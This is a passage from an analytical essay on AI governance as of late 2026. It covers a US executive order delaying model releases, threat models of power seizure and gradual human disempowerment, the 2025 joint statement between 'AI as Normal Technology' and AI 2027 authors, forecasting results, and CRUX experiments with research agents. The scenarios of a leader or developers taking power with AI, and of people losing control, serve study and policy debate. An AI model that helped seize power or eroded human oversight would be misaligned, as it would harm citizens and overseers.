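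However, the order arguably does not amount to licensing. A licensing law would normally make it illegal to release a model without permission, and the order requires no permission. The Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. OpenAI complied with a request, and its wider launch came only 12 days after the preview.

Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose two of its best models has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. In practice, the government decided when the public could use GPT-5.6. The arrangement also lacks the published standards and means of appeal that an ordinary licensing system usually has. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. The administration reportedly completed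 the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

Secrecy makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democrats the same status, or approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened. The think tank grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

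The arrangement combines what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience with what they call nonproliferation. Testing a model before release can provide early warning, and early access can help defenders repair software before attackers get the same tool. But they list export controls and licences as examples of nonproliferation, and an unpublished framework conflicts with their demand for transparency. They also prefer several regulators to one, so that a single mistaken or biased official can do less damage.

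The episode weakens their claim about enforcement in one respect. Controlling every copy of a powerful model may be impossible, but the Commerce Department needed only one action to make a leading American company withdraw two. The government has no such power over Kimi's developer in China, so any delay to American models gives open Chinese ones time to catch up with what Americans can buy. A wait of 90 days, the limit in the earlier draft, would give them three times as long as a wait of 30. (Chinese progress might slow as well if it depends on learning from the outputs of new American models.)

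The episode is partly reassuring for Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that AI companies will become powerful enough to shape the government. In June the government overruled one of the strongest of these companies, which is good evidence that they are not close to capturing it. It is weaker evidence that the government will protect people's influence, because the classified test measures hacking ability, not whether a model replaces workers or officials. The controls also did little to slow competition, since Anthropic's customers could use other companies' models for those 19 days.

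The same evidence supports nonplus' low estimate for company leaders acting alone, because the government noticed a powerful company and stopped it. But it also suggests a higher estimate for a president and a company acting together, because a president who can delay one company's product and approve another's has something valuable to offer a company in return for its help. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the right to receive reports. The commitment adds to the important arrangements that citizens and legislators cannot inspect, though it is far from a conspiracy to take power.

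Congress could keep the government's power to stop a dangerous model while making that power harder to abuse. The Center for American Progress recommends mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. Both camps have reason to support such rules, because Narayanan and Kapoor would want officials to justify any restriction, and Kulveit and colleagues would want citizens to keep real influence over the state.

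### Spreading power without intensifying competition

Better rules for officials would not settle how many organisations should have the strongest models. Suppose a leader who wants to seize power needs help from every leading developer, because any that refused could help others resist, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing. Suppose also that developers will keep people in charge of some risky decision only as long as all their rivals do, and that each has a 90% chance of keeping them in charge if its rivals do. These numbers are invented, and for now the developers' choices are independent.

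| Number of leading developers | Chance that all help the leader | Chance that all keep people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 35% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 12% |

Going from one developer to three removes most of the danger that someone seizes power, but also some of the developers' restraint. Going from three to 20 adds little protection and removes nearly all the remaining restraint. This fits the story in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where about 20 leading companies compete and even the powerful eventually lose control. On these assumptions, a few developers would be safer than one or many.

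But the developers' choices may not be independent. Two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. If there were a 20% chance that one government could compel every developer in its territory, the danger would stay above 20% however many developers were there. Developers in other countries and models that people had already downloaded would offer more protection. This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for open release, though it does nothing to restore restraint.

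The table also leaves out the companies that use AI, which usually matter more to a worker than the companies that develop it. In the earlier example of a product with ten tasks, a worker earned 10 for a task that a machine could do for 1. If many developers offer the machine, its price falls towards 1, and customers or the firm gain most of the saving. A sole developer could charge 9, making a profit of 8, and the firm would still save money by replacing the worker. Restricting the number of developers would therefore not save her job unless it also slowed the improvement of AI or kept firms from using it. It would mainly shift the profits from replacing her to a few developers.

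That makes nonproliferation a poor remedy for gradual disempowerment, at least within one country. Most of the limits Kulveit and colleagues propose apply to how AI is used. A rule that a doctor must approve a treatment applies to a hospital whether it runs Kimi or a closed American model, and a regulator can inspect the hospital without controlling the model. Such rules would let a country spread access widely while protecting some human decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for regulating use over development also supports such rules, provided the rules leave room for different methods of oversight.

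The same conflict arises between countries, because a foreign competitor can download the same open model, ignore the rules about human approval and sell its services more cheaply. Open weights make this easier because no developer can refuse to supply a reckless customer, and users can remove built-in limits. The developer of a closed model could require human oversight, but only if no rival offered an equally good model without that requirement. Restricting access to the strongest models could slow such a race if the main AI powers acted together. They would then need to trust a small group of governments and companies with the most powerful technology, which is the situation that Forethought's researchers fear.

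Sharing access without publishing the weights would avoid part of the problem. Davidson and his co-authors want to empower several groups to prevent a coup, and Hadshar has suggested giving the best AI to several branches of government. A legislature, a court and an independent auditor could each use a leading model to examine what ministers were doing, without adding developers to the race. But if the court relied on a company's servers, an order like the one in June could cut off its access while it was investigating the government. Nobody could withdraw a model the court had downloaded, though that model might be less capable.

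## The 2025 joint statement and how its forecasts have fared

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published eleven points of common ground with three *AI 2027* authors, who expect superintelligence soon. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly build systems far beyond human ability. No structural risk theorist took part in the statement. The points include several rules for advanced AI and some forecasts, and a year of rapid progress has already tested several of the forecasts.

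### The argument behind the statement

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both appeared in April 2025, and readers came to treat them as the fast and slow sides of one debate about AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", replied that year with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. The group expected AI to begin recursively improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and the resulting models to overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

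The AI Futures Project also disputed the evidence for slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at cautious adopters such as hospitals and courts, but the AI Futures Project argued that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, yet a study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. The argument is close to the third premise of gradual disempowerment, that competition favours whoever adopts first. The 76% figure is weaker evidence that AI has changed medicine, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

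Narayanan and Kapoor blame safety limits for the slow development of self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project also objected to this explanation, noting that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It concluded that the delay came mainly from how much data AI needs to learn a skill, an amount developers can reduce. If so, AI may take over some of the tasks that keep people in work sooner than the history of self-driving cars suggests.

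In its reply, the AI Futures Project also rejected the category of "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted catastrophic misalignment with nuclear war, but skilled forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, in one case by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project therefore thought the two risks differ only in degree. It compared people who set speculative risks aside to those who doubted in early March 2020 that COVID-19 would spread as widely as its growth implied.

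In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the article that Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it until it represented their views.

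### Which points a structural risk theorist could sign

The authors also call strong AGI, which would match top human experts at virtually everything, "humans in the cloud". A benchmark "saturates" when AI matches or beats experts on it. The table gives the view a structural risk theorist would likely take on each point, based on the arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues.

| Point in the joint statement | Likely structural view |
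|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Doubtful, because harm can build up earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Agree |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | Can agree |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Can agree |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Agree |
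| 6. AI alignment is unsolved | Agree, but solving it would not be enough |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Agree, and would keep the rule for longer |
| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Agree |
| 9. Governments need the capacity to track AI | Agree, and would track people's influence too |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Doubtful |
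| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | Agree, but an open and gradual loss of influence could be as bad |

The seventh point comes closest to structural concerns. The authors say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and their extreme examples include nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing control of the last two. But in a footnote the AI 2027 authors allow for handing important decisions to AI later, once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control. That would not reassure Kulveit and colleagues, since a ministry run by perfectly obedient AI would still not need its officials. The rule is also easier to apply to a single transfer of control than to a minister who gradually stops questioning an AI's recommendations.

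To increase transparency, the authors want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to hire technical experts who can follow how AI improves and spreads, and to coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves. The US government has since built some of this capacity with an unpublished framework for testing models, but it has not provided the transparency the authors want.

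The eleventh point is about companies that try to automate their own research. The two teams disagree about whether this would cause an "intelligence explosion" or run into obstacles such as a lack of real-world data, but they agree that rapid, secret gains in capability could be catastrophic. They want companies to tell the public about capability trends, safety incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models. Someone who fears a coup by a few people with exclusive access to AI would have the same reason to want this disclosure. Disclosure would help less against gradual disempowerment, most of which could happen publicly.

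Structural risk theorists would find the first and tenth points hardest to accept. The first includes a forecast that, until strong AGI arrives, people whose tasks AI automates will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires only many ordinary AI systems, so she could accept that forecast and still deny that the period before strong AGI will be safe. The tenth includes a caution against "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". But Kulveit and colleagues worry about successful adoption, and would want to know in each case whether the institution could still function if people withdrew their cooperation.

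The joint statement does not cover inequality or democratic decline, although seven months earlier Narayanan and Kapoor had ranked both above catastrophic misalignment. This is probably because the authors were looking for agreement between two teams who had argued mainly about speed and superintelligence. A workshop with Kasirzadeh or Kulveit would probably have started with different topics. A legislator who used the eleven points as a checklist would get sensible rules for AI laboratories and critical systems, but nothing about wages, taxes or elections.

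### Benchmarks and new science

The forecast about benchmarks is on course. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. One such benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

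Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such scores would not change their minds about jobs. In the joint statement they argue that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they do not measure what people think they measure. A model that fixes isolated software faults better than any engineer may still be unable to do an engineer's job. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This forecast is much bolder than anything else in the eleven points, and Kulveit and colleagues would have to reject it.

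The forecast about science has already failed. All the authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, and on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page proof by its model Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

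The fact that people posed the problems is a weak defense of the forecast, because human scientists also work on problems that other people pose, and nobody calls their discoveries dependent for that reason. Someone could also defend the forecast by counting only sciences that need experiments. The mistake was common. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

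Other forecasts in the statement are still open. The authors thought that AI might be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website even at the end of 2029. They expected people to still be doing most jobs at the start of 2029, which fits the employment figures for 2026. They disagreed less about what follows than the titles of their work suggest, since Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

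### Parity between human and AI forecasters

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that good human teams are already close to that limit.

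The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
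| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. But the forecaster de Neufville (2026) had warned in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

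Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie is not meaningful outperformance. But the scores changed too little between spring and summer 2026 to show whether AI had reached a natural limit or was about to pass the best human teams. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argued that someone in 1980 might have put the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits, but that individual "superforecasters" later beat the pundits, and teams of superforecasters then beat those individuals.

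Forecasters could lose their jobs even if AI never becomes more accurate than they are. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and de Neufville says that an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. If both are equally accurate, a customer has little reason to pay for the slower team. The second premise of gradual disempowerment requires AI to be more competitive than people, and AI can meet that requirement by being cheaper, without being more accurate.

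For now, some of the most useful forecasts are harder to automate. For example, a minister wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not just what the rate will be. Alexander reports that AI did much worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought it was still behind the best people but expected it to improve gradually, so this may be another task that keeps its value only until AI learns it.

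### What the CRUX experiments found

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to evidence of rapid progress by repeating that AI's effects depend on deployment and arguing that current agents still fail at research whose results a computer cannot easily check. The evidence for the second claim comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) proposed this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

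For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central question of each paper for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors and access to the web. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in unusual detail. Because their own paper was not public, the agent could not look up their answer.

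They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents failed mainly in their judgement. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six ideas, rejected them all on weak evidence within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

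When their own AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, both agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question failed in many of the same ways, but it spent its full $3,000 in just over two days.

The experiments covered only two questions, a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what widely available agents could do in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about labs' unreleased models.

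The proofs from that autumn make the results harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly point out that a computer can often check a proof, whereas no program can determine whether a research direction is worth pursuing. But Kirgis and colleagues also blamed a lack of creativity and an inability to abandon failing approaches, and a model that solves hundreds of open problems must be able to think creatively and abandon failing approaches in mathematics. The remaining weakness may be narrower than a general lack of creativity, and developers could reduce it if they find a reliable way to reward good research judgement.

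The runs also count against one of the joint statement's forecasts, that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. The CRUX agents did the work badly, but they worked for six days without needing someone to tell them what to do next. There were only three interventions, for a software fault, a longer deadline and a clearer rewrite.

### Whether the framework could fail

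In their newsletter article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law to explain why a partial failure matters so much. The law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it becomes faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of research by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If half of the work becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole becomes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

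The overall speedup depends heavily on the share of work that AI does not accelerate. If AI speeds up 90% of the work a hundredfold, research becomes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. So the law does not guarantee slow progress, and removing one of the last obstacles can have a much larger effect than removing the first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing that if the obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove, "we should expect dramatic returns". They also warn that new obstacles may appear once agents can do open-ended research, which would let them explain a success in CRUX without revising their view of society.

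Their claim about deployment is even harder to test. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is the causal chain, not any particular effect of AI. They call this "a very weak claim" that many readers find "almost tautological". No mathematical proof could refute it. Their opponents could accept it, since AI changes the world in "AI 2027" largely because laboratories, governments and armies use it.

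Some evidence suggests that the chain still deserves attention. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor describe his predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. One forecaster's record isn't conclusive, but it shows that someone can predict the technology's progress well and still misjudge what people will do with it.

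Their advice depends on a stronger claim, that the later links in the chain are slow enough for institutions to act. In the joint statement, they accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. Counted from publication, that decade ends in November 2035. The AI 2027 authors' median dates all fall by that year, so the two teams have made nearly opposite, testable predictions.

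The concession makes the framework refutable, but too late for the refutation to be much help. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and do not think anyone can build it in a laboratory alone. A model that matched top experts on every test but had not been used outside the laboratory would therefore not meet their condition. By the time a model did meet it, institutions would have lost most of the time they were supposed to have. Narayanan and Kapoor give an earlier warning sign in a footnote, where they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made the same exception in his 2026 keynote.

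The condition is also a poor test of gradual disempowerment. If AI took 20 years to replace most officials and workers, the framework would pass because strong AGI had not arrived by the deadline, yet people could still permanently lose their influence. To test for that, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to name an institutional change, as well as a date for a technology, that would show their confidence was misplaced.

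### STABL and the place of structural risk theorists

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani launched a non-profit to study such questions, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They base it on four theses: advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly; human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will; institutions provide stability but need serious reform; and managing the risks will take many defences, of which alignment is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

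They place their view on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

| | Takes bottlenecks less seriously | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinists, including many AI chief executives and some of their strongest critics | STABL |
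| **Takes AI's potential less seriously** | No group named | People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed |

In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Someone who treats institutions as fixed replies only that clinical trials take years. Someone who takes the STABL view would ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe, such as by simulating some of them on computers.

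Structural risk theorists clearly belong in the top half of the chart, but their horizontal position is harder to decide. Zwetsloot and Dafoe fit beside STABL, since they explain a technology's effects by the incentives around it. So does Kasirzadeh, whose scenario depends on how institutions fail. Kulveit and colleagues study institutions just as closely, but they expect competition to wear down the bottlenecks until little human work is left to slow AI. If Jedlička's charge of determinism is right, they belong on the left. But the horizontal axis combines two questions, whether bottlenecks matter and whether they will last. Kulveit and colleagues would say that bottlenecks matter but won't last, so they start beside STABL and move left as AI replaces people.

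Kulveit and colleagues also value some bottlenecks for preserving human influence, a reason that STABL's chart leaves out. Simulating part of a drug trial might save many lives and would take little influence away from patients. Replacing the officials who review benefit claims would also speed up a process, but it would remove people who can refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues might want to keep those officials even if AI made better decisions, which would make them look like defenders of the status quo on STABL's chart.
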